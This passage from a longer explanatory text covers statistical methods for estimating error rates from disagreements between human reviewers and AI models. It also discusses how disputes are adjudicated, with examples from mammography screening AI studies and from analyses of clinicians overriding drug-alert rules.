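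An auditor who wants only the error rates should devote more of the checks to agreements. A random sample of 1,400 of all 10,000 cases takes the same number of checks and gives the model's error rate to within about 1.1 percentage points. The practical reason to check every disagreement is that each one contains an error that someone may still be able to correct.

Hawkins and colleagues worked out the estimates and standard errors for sampling agreements, an idea they credit to a researcher named Meier. For each combination of answers, the analyst multiplies its share of all cases by the proportion that the better judge finds positive, then adds up the results. In their example, which uses invented numbers, two tests classify 3,000 specimens and a perfect test checks 200 from each of the four combinations. The new test detects 90 per cent of the specimens that the older one calls positive,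 but its true sensitivity is 95.6 per cent, give or take 1.4 points. A plain random sample would have needed about 1,450 checks with the perfect test for the same precision, instead of 800. The method makes no assumption about whether the two tests' errors are independent.

Shared errors may exist even when a sample contains none. In that case, a rule of thumb called the rule of three puts the upper 95 per cent limit on the error rate at three divided by the sample size. If the Stockholm researchers had re-examined 300 of the 3,517 scans that all five readers called clear and had found no blood, the limit would have been 1 per cent. That would still have allowed about 35 missed bleeds among the 3,517 scans, compared with the 176 bleeds they confirmed.

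A recent audit of CyberGym used this kind of sampling. CyberGym tests AI agents on 1,507 tasks, each of which requires the agent to reproduce a known software vulnerability. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, November 2026) examined whether the description, patch and program versions supplied with each task concern the same flaw as its crash report. A language model sorted every task into one of five categories twice, without access to its earlier answer. The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and human experts settled the other 107. In four of those 107, neither round had chosen the right category, so the extra term in the identity covers them.

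Ding and Wu then drew 90 of the 1,400 agreements, and two reviewers who did not know the model's answers examined each one. The reviewers overturned two labels. Both came from a group of 149 tasks labelled with the same fault, and the reviewers had examined 25 tasks from that group. Because Ding and Wu sampled a larger share of some groups than of others, the raw rate of two in 90 would be misleading. Weighting each group by its size gives an error rate of 0.85 per cent, or about 12 wrong labels among the 1,400.

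That figure may be too low. In most of the agreements (1,134 tasks), both rounds found nothing wrong, so any faults the model missed twice would be among these. The reviewers checked only 40 of them and found no errors, but the rule of three gives an upper limit of 7.5 per cent, or 85 tasks. Ding and Wu report this limit and do not treat 0.85 per cent as a ceiling. Their two judges were also the same model with the same prompt, so they probably share more errors than a person and a model would.

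How an auditor divides a sample matters more when the sample is small. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5, a language model, on multiple-choice questions with known answers. They grouped the model's answers by its stated confidence and drew a random sample from each group. With 200 checks, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 4.6 points when they divided the checks equally among the groups, and 2.5 points when they divided them in proportion to group size. The method works even if the model's stated confidence is inaccurate, because the estimate depends only on sampling randomly within each group and weighting the groups correctly.

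### When the checkers make mistakes

The calculations so far assume that whoever checks a case gets it right. Even a good checker can distort the estimate of shared errors, because real errors are so rare among the agreements that a few false alarms can equal them in number.

Suppose the person checking the 500 agreements wrongly rejects 2 per cent of correct answers and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of incorrect ones. The checker catches about 15 of the 16 or 17 shared errors in the sample, but also rejects about 10 correct answers. Scaling up these 25 or so rejections gives an estimate of about 450 shared errors among all the agreements, when the true number is 300.

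Choi and colleagues, whose paper appeared in October 2026, give a correction for this:

true accuracy = (*r* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

Here *r* is the share of answers that the checker accepts, and *s* and *α* are the probabilities that it accepts a correct answer and an incorrect one, respectively. Epidemiologists have used the same algebra since the 1970s to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. In the example, *r* is 0.951, *s* is 0.98 and *α* is 0.10, so the formula gives 0.851 divided by 0.88, or 0.967. This means 3.3 per cent of the agreements are wrong, which brings the estimate back to 300.

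The correction makes the estimate less precise, because dividing by *s* − *α* magnifies the sampling error. The magnification is greater when the checker is worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The values of *s* and *α* must also be estimated, usually from cases whose answers are already settled. If the organisation had estimated them from 200 correct answers and 50 incorrect ones, the margin of error on the 300 shared errors would grow from about 140 to about 270. Checking more agreements would remove only part of this margin, because *s* and *α* would still be uncertain.

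The formula also assumes that the checker is as reliable on the sampled cases as on the settled ones. This is doubtful for shared errors, because a faint bleed that both the radiologist and the software missed is likely to be harder than average for the checker too. If the checker accepted half of the shared errors but the analyst assumed 10 per cent, the corrected estimate would be about 160 instead of 300. Choi and colleagues derived the correction mathematically and did not test it on real human checkers. They also point out that if nobody knows how reliable the checkers are, a single human judgment per case is generally not enough to determine accuracy. The organisation then needs repeated judgments, or some cases that it has settled by a more reliable method.

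An LLM judge (a language model that grades answers) could check all 9,100 agreements, but the same formula applies to it, and people would still have to label enough cases to estimate its *s* and *α*. Choi and colleagues compared the number of human labels this would take with the number needed to check a plain random sample by hand. They paired judges with models whose answers the judges graded. Using the judge would have required fewer human labels in only six of 56 pairings on text questions, and in none on questions with images.

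A judge's accuracy was a poor guide to its usefulness. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about GPT-5.5's answers 84 per cent of the time, but estimating its error rates would have taken about four times as many human labels as checking by hand. GPT-5.5 answers about 81 per cent of these questions correctly, so a judge that approved every answer would be right about 81 per cent of the time. The problem is worse among agreements, about 97 per cent of which are correct in the second log. A judge that approved all of them would be about 97 per cent accurate but would find no shared errors.

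### Cohen's kappa

Studies that compare people with models often report Cohen's kappa in place of an error rate. Kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for chance. Two judges who both answer "no" to nearly everything will agree most of the time even if neither has looked at the case. The analyst therefore works out how often they would agree if each gave the same overall proportions of "yes" and "no" but at random, and calculates:

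kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Kappa corrects agreement for chance, but it still does not measure accuracy. Suppose that half of the 10,000 cases are positive and that each judge errs equally often on positive and negative cases. Chance agreement is then 50 per cent. If errors are independent, the judges agree on 86 per cent of cases and kappa is 0.72. If they share 300 errors, they agree on 91 per cent and kappa rises to 0.82 because they make more of the same mistakes.

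Kappa also depends on prevalence, the share of cases that are truly positive. In the next table, the two judges' error rates stay at 10 and 5 per cent, their errors are independent, and only the prevalence changes.

| Share of cases that are positive | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 per cent | 86 per cent | 50 per cent | 0.72 |
| 10 per cent | 86 per cent | 73 per cent | 0.48 |
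| 2 per cent | 86 per cent | 83 per cent | 0.17 |

A reviewer and a model with a kappa of 0.72 in a specialist clinic could have a kappa of 0.17 in a screening programme without either of them becoming less accurate. Differences in kappa between hospitals or between years may therefore be due more to differences in the patients than to how well the reviewer and the model perform.

Other measures of agreement have the same weakness, and they can change in opposite directions. The FDA repeats its example with four times as many people who do not have the condition, and with both tests performing as before. Overall agreement rises from 95.9 to 97.5 per cent. But among people who test positive on the older test, the share who also test positive on the new one falls from 90.9 to 76.8 per cent, and kappa falls from 0.87 to 0.81. The FDA discourages using either kappa or overall agreement alone,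 and asks for the full table of counts with separate rates of agreement on positives and negatives. An organisation that publishes a kappa for its reviewers and its model should also publish that table and both rates, because readers cannot recover the four counts from a single number.

### Estimating errors without a reference standard

Statisticians have also tried to estimate error rates without anyone checking the answers. A latent class model treats the correct answer to each case as unknown and estimates the error rates that would best explain the pattern of answers in the log.

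In 1979, Dawid and Skene published an influential method for estimating the error rates of several doctors who had assessed the same patients. The procedure starts with a provisional answer for each case, such as the majority vote. It uses these answers to estimate how often each judge makes each kind of mistake. It then recalculates how likely each possible answer is on every case, giving more weight to the judges who seem more reliable, and repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change.

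The answers of one reviewer and one model don't provide enough information to estimate their error rates. Two yes-or-no answers have four combinations, whose shares must add up to 1, so the log provides only three independent numbers. There are five unknowns, which are how often each judge misses a positive case, how often each gives a false alarm, and how common positive cases are. Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that the equations can be solved if the cases come from two groups, such as two hospitals, with different proportions of positive cases, and each judge's error rates are the same in both. The log then provides six independent numbers for six unknowns (four error rates and two prevalences). Adding a third judge instead of a second group also works, because it gives seven independent numbers for seven unknowns.

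These solutions assume that the judges' errors are independent for a given correct answer. For example, if a scan shows a bleed, the software must be no more likely to miss it when the radiologist does. If the errors are not independent, the shared-error rates are additional unknowns, and the equations no longer have a single solution.

Suppose the cases in both logs come from two hospitals, with half of the cases positive in one and a tenth in the other. Suppose also that each judge makes errors at the same rate on positive and negative cases. If the judges' errors are independent, Hui and Walter's method recovers the correct error rates of 10 and 5 per cent. If the judges share 300 errors, it gives 7.3 and 2.0 per cent. Discrepant analysis gave almost the same wrong rates, even after someone had checked 900 cases. The cause is similar, because Hui and Walter's method treats most of the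 shared errors as correct agreements. Its solution also reproduces the counts from both hospitals exactly, so nobody could tell from the log that the estimated error rates are wrong.

Hawkins and colleagues call the assumption of independence "highly questionable" in most cases. The FDA recommends reporting the range of results from several models, because different models can fit the same data equally well but give very different estimates of sensitivity and specificity.

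With more judges, an analyst can drop the assumption of independent errors for some of them. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* uses results from patients who each took four chlamydia tests. Two of the tests look for the bacterium's DNA by similar means, so the analysis allows their errors to be related. It treats the other two tests as independent of them and of each other. This grouping is based on biology rather than on the counts. The similarity between the DNA tests also suggests that one is a poor choice for confirming the other's results, since both may be wrong about the same specimens.

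An auditor with answers from two human reviewers and two language models could group the two models in the same way. But if some cases are hard for both people and models, all four judges will share errors on them, and no such grouping will account for those errors. If someone reliable checks a random sample of a few hundred agreements, the auditor can estimate the shared errors without assuming that the judges err independently, and use that estimate to check whether the latent class model's estimates are believable.

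## Deciding who was right

An error rate calculated from a disagreement log depends on how the organisation settled the disagreements. In the Netherlands, for example, two people read every screening mammogram (an X-ray of the breast). *Finding the optimal recall rate in breast cancer screening* describes three ways to settle a disagreement between them. The second reader can look again knowing what the first decided, the two can try to agree through discussion, or an independent third reader can decide. A model can't join a discussion, but a hospital can bring in another person, order a further test, wait for the outcome, or ask its reviewer to look again.

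| Method | Cost | Delay | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer looks again | A little of the reviewer's time | Almost none | Low, because reviewers are judging their own answers |
| A third reader decides | One more expert reading | Minutes to days | Depends on what the third reader knows about the earlier answers |
| A panel decides | Several experts' time | Days to weeks | Better than one person if the members answer separately first |
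| Further test, such as a biopsy | High, with some risk to the patient | Days to weeks | High, but only some cases get one |
| Later outcome | Mostly record-keeping | Months to years | High, unless the decision affected the outcome |

Breast screening provides the best evidence on these methods, because screening programmes use nearly all of them on the same women. Typically, two people read each mammogram, and if they disagree, an arbitrator or a group decides whether to recall the woman for further tests. Some cancers are found only later, either when they cause symptoms before the next screening is due (interval cancers) or at that screening.

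### Alerts that nobody tests

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a German study. A radiologist using the software first read each mammogram without its help. If the radiologist called the mammogram normal and the software rated it highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert marked the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to accept or reject it.

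At least one of the two radiologists used the software for 260,739 women. The software rated 3,959 of their mammograms suspicious enough for an alert, but showed the alert only for the 2,233 that a radiologist using it had called normal. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of these alerts, which led to 541 recalls. Tests found cancer in 204 of the women recalled.

Further tests confirmed 204 alerts and found no cancer in 337 cases. The other 1,692 alerts remained unsettled, because women who aren't recalled don't have biopsies. If all the unsettled alerts were false alarms, 9 per cent of the software's alerts would be correct. Leaving them out would raise the figure to 38 per cent, which is probably too high because radiologists chose the most suspicious cases for recall. Eisemann and colleagues say that the radiologists could have been right to reject the alerts or could have missed cancers, and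 planned to use two to three years of follow-up to find out.

The paper also says that the 204 cancers "would have been missed otherwise". This is probably too strong, since a second radiologist read each mammogram and might have reported some of the cancers. But the adjusted detection rate was 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.7 without it, a difference of about 260 cancers in a group of this size. The margin of error is wide, but many of the 204 may well have been missed without the software.

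The software also labelled 154,891 of the mammograms as normal. Radiologists sent 8,032 of these to a consensus conference anyway, which led to 1,905 recalls and 20 cancers. Only about 1 per cent of these recalls found cancer, compared with 38 per cent of those that followed an accepted alert. The comparison may make the software look better than it was, because radiologists could see the "normal" label in their work list and may have looked less carefully for cancers it had missed. The conference was also not independent, because it included both original readers and a head radiologist.

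*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes the GEMINI study in Scotland. Two people read the mammograms of 10,889 women, and the clinic settled any disagreement between them before anyone saw what the software had found. The software had flagged 1,345 women whom the clinic had decided not to recall. Arbitrators looked at these mammograms again and recalled 55 of the women, 11 of whom had cancer. Four of the 11 had already been through routine arbitration, where the clinic had wrongly decided not to recall them.

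The extra reviews took little time, with arbitrators spending 30 seconds or less on 848 of the 1,345 cases. They recalled seven women from those 848 cases, and three of the seven had cancer. The quick decisions were not necessarily careless, because an ordinary reading takes only about a minute and many of the flags were easy to explain. In 54 per cent of the cases that arbitrators dismissed, an earlier mammogram had looked much the same. However, they dismissed 1,290 flags, and the three-year follow-up needed to test those decisions was not yet available.

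Clinics in Hungary had used software in this way since 2021. In *Prospective implementation of AI-assisted screen reading to improve early detection*, Ng, Oberije and colleagues (2023) reported 70 more recalls, which found 24 more cancers. In an extended pilot, three arbitrators reviewed every flagged case, and one of them made the final decision after considering all three opinions. They recalled 22 women, of whom 13 had cancer. In routine use, a single arbitrator decided each case, and 11 of the 48 women recalled had cancer.

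The panel seems to have been more selective, but the pilot and routine use differed in more than the number of arbitrators. The clinics had raised the software's threshold before routine use. During the pilot, the women under review had already received a normal result, so arbitrators may have been reluctant to recall them without strong evidence. Several of the researchers worked for the software's vendor.

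### When follow-up contradicts the arbitrator

Researchers can test dismissals without waiting years by using old mammograms from women whose later history they know. Warren, Venton and colleagues did this in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026). They selected 50,000 women from two London centres in the National Health Service (NHS) programme and had usable data on 45,602. They compared two arrangements, one using the original decisions of both human readers and the other replacing the second reader with software from Google, which employed some of the researchers. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, then arbitrated 8,732 cases from the two arrangements. The researchers checked the results against cancers diagnosed within 39 months of the mammogram. The new arbitration could not affect who had a biopsy, because the women's care had taken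 place years earlier.

The next table, calculated from the study's percentages, shows how many of the cancers each arrangement would have recalled. Before arbitration, a recall by either reader counts.

| When the cancer came to light | Total | Two people, before arbitration | Two people, after | Person and software, before arbitration | Person and software, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At that screening | 352 | 352 | 326 | 349 | 325 |
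| Between screenings | 136 | 21 | 8 | 44 | 12 |
| At the next screening | 235 | 30 | 13 | 80 | 19 |

The human readers have a perfect score in the first row by definition, because a cancer could count as found at that screening only if the original readers had led the clinic to recall the woman.

Arbitration removed most false alarms, which is the main thing screening programmes want from it. When the software was the second reader, at least one reader flagged 11.8 per cent of women without cancer for recall, and arbitration reduced this to 3.2 per cent. But arbitration also removed most of the software's advantage in finding cancers early. Before arbitration, a person and the software together would have recalled 124 of the 371 women whose cancers were found later, compared with 51 for two people. After arbitration, the numbers fell to 31 and 21.

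The arbitrators overruled 93 correct recalls by the software. Of the women recalled, 13 had cancers found at that screening, 28 had interval cancers and 52 had cancers found at the next screening. The arbitrators also rightly overruled 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false alarms, or 74 per cent. Based on its reported sensitivity, the software had recalled about 105 of the women whose cancers were found after that screening, and the arbitrators overruled 80 of those recalls, or about three-quarters. They were therefore about as likely to overrule the software when it had correctly flagged one of these later cancers as when it had raised a false alarm.

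The arbitrators weren't necessarily careless. Experts had marked the location of the cancer for 84 of the 93 women, and in 36 of these cases the software had not marked the cancer. The woman it recalled did have cancer, but an arbitrator who saw nothing in the marked area was right about that area. In another 24 cases the software had marked only the cancer. In the rest it had marked the cancer along with other areas, or only one of several cancers.

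The arbitrators also had information that the software lacked. About 75 per cent of the 93 women had an earlier mammogram for comparison, against about half of all the women whose cases went to arbitration with the software as second reader. Seeing no change between mammograms is usually reassuring, but it may have misled the arbitrators here. Some of the cancers were also probably not visible yet. Ng and colleagues cite an estimate that only 22 per cent of interval cancers can be seen in retrospect on the previous mammogram.

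More disagreement also means more arbitration. At the centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations rose from 891 to 2,158 when the software replaced the second reader. Warren and colleagues estimate that total reading time there would still fall by 36 per cent if an arbitration takes five times as long as a single reading.

### The arbitrator as the reference standard

If a hospital recorded these arbitrators' decisions as the correct answers, it would count the software's 93 correct recalls as false alarms. It would also count 817 false alarms as correct because the arbitrators let them stand. Tests would soon reveal those 817 errors, because the women would be recalled. But the hospital would not learn of most of the 93 cancers until the women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening, and someone would then have to remember to correct the log.

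The 93 cancers are about 4 per cent of the 2,400 recalls that the arbitrators overruled. The arbitrators' decisions are therefore a reasonable guide to how many of those recalls were false alarms, but a poor guide to whether the software finds cancers that people miss, which is one of the main reasons for using it.

Kühl, Elhakim and colleagues (2023) also show this bias in *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms*. They ran a detector on 249,402 past screenings in Southern Denmark and set its threshold to match the sensitivity of the first human readers. Both found about 64 per cent of the cancers diagnosed at screening or in the following two years. But of the cancers found at screening alone, the software detected 79 per cent and the first readers 85 per cent. The programme's own readers and arbitrators had decided which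 women to recall, so counting only these cancers gives the software no credit for detecting cancers the programme missed.

The length of follow-up also affects how good the arbitrators appear. The Danish arbitrators recalled half of the women whose mammograms had divided two human readers, including 91 per cent of those with cancer, but a cancer first found at the next screening did not count against them. In London, the person and the software, after arbitration, caught 92 per cent of the cancers found at that screening but 49 per cent of all those diagnosed within 39 months. Longer follow-up reveals more missed cancers, but it also counts tumours as missed when they were too small to see or had not yet formed. An organisation should choose the period before it looks at the results, because otherwise it could pick the one that favours its reviewers or its model.

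By the time an outcome is known, the model may have changed. In PRAIM, the vendor updated the underlying AI models three times in less than two years of data collection. Following up a rejected alert may therefore show whether an old version was right, which gives limited help in deciding whether to trust the current one.

A biopsy can establish that the software and not the radiologist was right about the diagnosis, but it can't show whether finding the cancer helped the woman. Of the 204 cancers found after a safety-net alert, 61 were ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond the milk ducts. Some of these would never have caused harm.

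Many organisations, such as exam boards and online platforms, have to rely on further human judgments because no later event will show what mark an essay deserved or whether a post was offensive. For them, it matters even more who makes those judgments and what that person knows.

### Two studies in which people were mostly right

*AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a commercial detector's output with radiologists' reports on 650 chest scans. The detector looks for lung nodules, small spots that are occasionally cancer. Its output differed from the report in some way on 546 scans, or 84 per cent, and a radiologist with 21 years of experience upheld the original report in all but two of those.

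The design made this result likely. One of the paper's three authors settled every case alone, with both the software's output and the original report on hand. The researchers did not check these decisions against biopsies or follow-up scans. The radiologists who wrote the reports also had access to the software's output, so they may already have considered and rejected some of its findings. Sodhi-Kalra and colleagues acknowledge that this access could have increased agreement between the software and the reports.

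It is also unclear what counts as being right for many of these discrepancies. The software and the report counted as agreeing only if they matched on the presence, number, size and location of nodules. In one example, the software measured a nodule at 8 mm and the radiologist measured it at 5 mm. A second radiologist can say which figure seems more reasonable, but that opinion doesn't establish the true diameter.

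The paper classes 340 of the discrepancies as serious because they involved nodules that could change the patient's care, which for solid nodules generally means at least 6 mm. Yet two of its three examples are nodules of 4 mm and 2 mm that the software missed. An adjudicator who simply trusted the reports would have produced almost the same result, so the figure of two in 546 is weak evidence of how often radiologists err, though the detector may well have performed badly.

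*External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children* (Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence. Without seeing the software's answers, seven radiologists read 336 X-ray images from 48 children with osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic condition that makes bones break easily. Two other specialists, who had the children's clinical details and any earlier images, set the reference standard by consensus. At least five of the seven radiologists disagreed with the software in 86 instances, and the radiologists were right in 76 of these (88 per cent). Most of the software's errors were missed fractures.

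The seven radiologists did not have the clinical details or earlier images that they would normally use, so they might do even better in practice. But counting only cases in which five or more of them disagreed with the software gives them the benefit of a majority vote. Individually, they had a much smaller advantage, with the average radiologist right about whether an image contained a fracture 84.6 per cent of the time, compared with 82.1 per cent for the software.

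In a second round of the same study, eight weeks later, the radiologists read the images again with the software's output available. On average, each changed about 37 answers to match the software, and about 31 of those changes were correct. Some of the radiologists might have changed their minds without it. Even so, the software was usually right when one radiologist switched to its answer, although it was usually wrong when most of them disagreed with it. A hospital where one radiologist reads each image should therefore not expect that radiologist to be right in 88 per cent of disagreements with the software.

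The fracture study's adjudicators were separate from its readers, but the reference standard was still human opinion. If the two specialists missed a fracture that the software had found, the study would have counted the finding as a false alarm.

### What the adjudicator knows

In most of these studies, the arbitrators knew the software's result. In London, the images they read showed the software's marks. In GEMINI and in Hungary, a case went to extra review only if the software had flagged it and the human readers had not recalled the woman, so the arbitrators could infer both results from the fact that they had received the case.

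Arbitration between people is often no more independent. The arbitrators in Southern Denmark could see both earlier decisions and had sometimes made one of those decisions themselves. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes five NHS screening services, and in four of them the ordinary readers were not blinded.

An experiment with teachers shows that the source of an answer can change how people correct it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (*PNAS Nexus*), Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 teachers in Greece to review a piece of student work with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. They told some teachers that a colleague had given the mark and others that an algorithm had. The mark was always wrong, as some teachers saw work that deserved 8 and others saw work that deserved 2. A checklist stated which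 of the student's five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out.

When the proposed mark was too low, teachers' own marks were on average about 1.6 points from the fair mark if they thought the proposal came from an algorithm, compared with 1.4 if they thought it came from a colleague. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the algorithm label increased the error by 0.3 points, or 22 per cent of the error under the human label. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no statistically significant difference.

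The effect is small, but it appeared on a task that required almost no judgment. The reason is less clear. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers saw a harsh algorithm as competent. This fits poorly with the researchers' survey, in which teachers rated the algorithm as less able than a human marker whether the mark was too low or too high.

Radiologists in Strasbourg seemed to react in the opposite way. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) gave four second readers the mammograms of 220 women, each with marks from either another radiologist or a detector. After adjusting for whether the first reading was correct, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high when the first reading came from the detector. The researchers also randomised whether second readers were told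 the source of the marks. Second readers corrected 19.1 per cent of errors when they knew the source and 13.6 per cent when they did not.

Many of the software's errors were false alarms that a person could easily recognise, such as large, harmless calcium deposits, so the higher odds don't necessarily mean that radiologists distrusted it. The random disclosure is better evidence that knowing the source matters, although it involved only four readers.

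These experiments don't provide a standard correction for an auditor to apply. Knowing that an answer came from a machine made teachers more lenient towards one kind of error, while knowing the source made radiologists more likely to correct errors in general. It is safer to hide the source where possible. The researchers in Strasbourg displayed every mark as the same kind of box so that its style would not reveal whether a person or the software had drawn it.

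Hiding who gave each answer does not stop the answers from influencing the adjudicator. It is better for adjudicators to record their own answer first, and then see the two competing answers in random order with no names attached. The cases should also include some on which the reviewer and the model agreed, both positive and negative. Otherwise adjudicators will know that every case is disputed. The agreed cases are also needed to estimate the errors that the reviewer and the model share.

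Adjudicators should still have the case history and any earlier images. In an experiment reported in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), this kind of information improved radiologists' performance, while AI predictions did not on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. An adjudicator who also assumes independence may take the model's agreement as separate confirmation, when both are responding to the same ambiguous shadow. But if adjudicators have information that the reviewer lacked, the log should record that, because a reviewer can be wrong about the diagnosis and still have made a reasonable decision with the information available.

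Sometimes an adjudicator has already seen the model's answer. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an LLM judge that scores teaching videos, the researcher who settled the correct scores had read the AI's comments. The study therefore also compared the results with a standard that the AI could not have influenced. Twelve experts had scored every video before seeing the AI's output, and the study averaged their scores after dropping the highest and lowest for each item. An organisation that has kept its blind readings can make the same comparison. If the model looks much more accurate against the adjudicator's answers than against the blind ones, the adjudicator may have been following the model.

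Few organisations can afford a blinded panel for every disagreement. A third reader can settle most of them, with a panel reviewing the serious cases and a random sample of the rest. Comparing the panel's answers with the third reader's on that sample gives an estimate of how often the third reader is wrong. The form should also let adjudicators answer "cannot tell" or "both acceptable", since the evidence may be inadequate or the rules unclear. If adjudicators have to name a winner, the log will include errors that nobody has established.

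## Finding faulty alerts and models from overrides

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) reports that prescribers at one Alabama hospital overrode 100,418 allergy alerts in 2023. The hospital could not realistically judge each one, but its alerts come from a limited number of rules. If staff can tell from the overrides which rule is faulty, they can fix it once and prevent its later false alarms.

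*User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert used at 15 primary care clinics. When a doctor opened a patient's record, the software looked for laboratory results indicating chronic kidney disease and for high blood pressure, both at that visit and at least once in the previous two years. If it found them, a box appeared with an explanation and a ready-made order for a drug and a blood test. To continue, the doctor had to accept the advice, postpone it to the next visit, or override it and choose a reason from a menu, with the option of typing a comment.

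Doctors overrode the alert 742 of the 1,243 times it appeared (59.6 per cent), but it still worked. In a randomised trial, blood pressure improved more among patients whose doctors saw the alert than among those whose doctors did not. Patients whose doctors saw it were also more likely to receive the recommended kind of order (49.9 per cent, compared with 34.6 per cent). The most common reason for an override was that the doctor would measure the blood pressure again. Many doctors seem to have closed the alert because it appeared before they had seen the patient, and then followed its advice later in the visit.

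Some of the acceptances were mistakes. In four cases a doctor appears to have signed the ready-made drug order by accident, and the error was discovered when the patient got in touch. One patient had found losartan, a blood pressure drug they had never taken, on a medication list. An auditor who looked only at overrides would have missed all four cases.

### Override rates and alert fatigue

In an outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, included in the review by Poly and colleagues, doctors overrode 77 per cent of drug-allergy alerts and 78 per cent of alerts about patients' kidney function. After checking the overrides against guidelines and patients' charts, the researchers judged 92 per cent of the allergy overrides appropriate, but only 12 per cent of the kidney overrides. A hospital that ranked its alerts by override rate would have treated the two types alike, even though it probably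 needed fewer allergy alerts and needed doctors to pay more attention to the kidney alerts.

Inappropriate overrides can also harm patients. In an intensive care study from the same review, researchers found 16.5 actual or potential adverse drug events per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.7 per 100 appropriate ones. A hospital that switches off an alert because doctors usually dismiss it may remove a warning they should have heeded.

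Doctors dismiss valid warnings partly because of alert fatigue, the loss of attention that comes from seeing too many alerts, most of them irrelevant. Dismissing an alert is usually right, so it becomes a habit, and doctors dismiss important alerts too.

Fatigue also makes overrides less useful as evidence. An override is informative only if doctors override false alerts more often than sound ones. At the Alabama hospital, prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of allergy alerts for drugs the patient had already received, and 98.8 per cent of the others. When the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they still overrode 98.5 per cent. An auditor there therefore learns almost nothing about a particular alert from knowing that someone overrode it.

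The stated reasons may not help much either. Doctors at the hospital told Masud and colleagues informally that they often expect a false alert and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, found that 37.7 per cent of overrides had no reason recorded and that 68 per cent of the few typed entries were nonsense, such as a single letter repeated. Reasons recorded elsewhere are more informative. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright, McEvoy and colleagues, 2019) found many that called the alert inaccurate. Other reasons left the matter to a colleague, who often couldn't see the message.

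### Reading the comments

Aaron and colleagues tested whether typed comments could reveal broken rules at a Boston hospital group. Between May 2015 and March 2017, 282 rules produced at least one alert, and 120 of them received ten or more comments. One researcher read up to 50 comments for each of these 120 rules (4,868 in total) and checked them against patients' records and the rule's logic. A second researcher reviewed the conclusions, and the two settled any differences by discussion.

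The researchers called a rule broken if at least one of its alerts had fired contrary to the rule's stated logic. If the logic worked as written but left out something important in the patient's record, they classed the rule as one that could be improved. They found 62 broken rules, 13 that could be improved and 45 with no fault. The 75 faulty rules made up 27 per cent of all rules in use, but the true share could be higher because nobody examined the 162 rules with fewer than ten comments.

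A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once, so the label does not show how often a rule misfired. Some rules misfired often. For example, one warned doctors if a patient taking digoxin, a heart drug, had low potassium or no recent potassium test, but it also fired when the laboratory had entered a word such as "hemolyzed" (meaning the sample's blood cells had burst) instead of a number. After the hospital corrected this, the rule's weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474.

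Another rule recommended a beta blocker, a type of heart drug, to patients who were already taking one, carvedilol. The drug database listed carvedilol under a separate class, which the rule did not include. One doctor responded "On carvedilol!!!!!!!" and another comment on the same rule read "you are stupid". A third rule recommended blood tests for patients on cyclosporine, even if they were only using it as eye drops. That rule worked as programmed, so the researchers classed it as one that could be improved.

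Aaron and colleagues then tried three automatic ways of ranking the 120 rules, to see which would put the 75 faulty ones nearest the top:

- The first divided the number of comments on a rule by the number of times it had fired.
- The second used the share of a rule's comments that contained irritated wording or punctuation, from a list that the researchers had compiled.
- The third used a naive Bayes classifier, a simple program that learns which words tend to occur in each category of text. A researcher trained it by marking ten comments per rule as worth investigating or not, and it then ranked rules by the share of comments it flagged.

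| Ranking | Faulty rules in top 10 | In top 20 | In top 30 | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments per alert | 5 | 8 | 14 | 0.487 |
| Irritated wording | 8 | 16 | 24 | 0.723 |
| Naive Bayes classifier | 9 | 17 | 26 | 0.738 |
| Average for a random order | 6.3 | 12.5 | 18.8 | 0.5 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty rule ranks above a randomly chosen sound one. By this measure, ranking rules by comment count was no better than chance, and the top 20 contained fewer faulty rules than a random order would have.

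Aaron and colleagues do not explain why, but there are two likely reasons. The first is that doctors often use the comment box for ordinary clinical notes, so a sound alert can attract many comments. In *Real-Time User Feedback to Support Clinical Decision Support System Improvement*, by Rubins, McCoy and colleagues (2022), 22 per cent of a sample of 200 comments gave a clinical reason for an exception, such as "Patient discharging today", and only 19 per cent were complaints that the alert had fired inappropriately. The second is that the ranking divides the number of comments by the number of alerts. Suppose a broken rule fires 10,000 times and draws 100 complaints, while a sound one fires 100 times and draws ten explanations. The sound rule has ten times the comment rate. The other two rankings avoid both problems because they depend on the content of the comments and divide by the number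 of comments.

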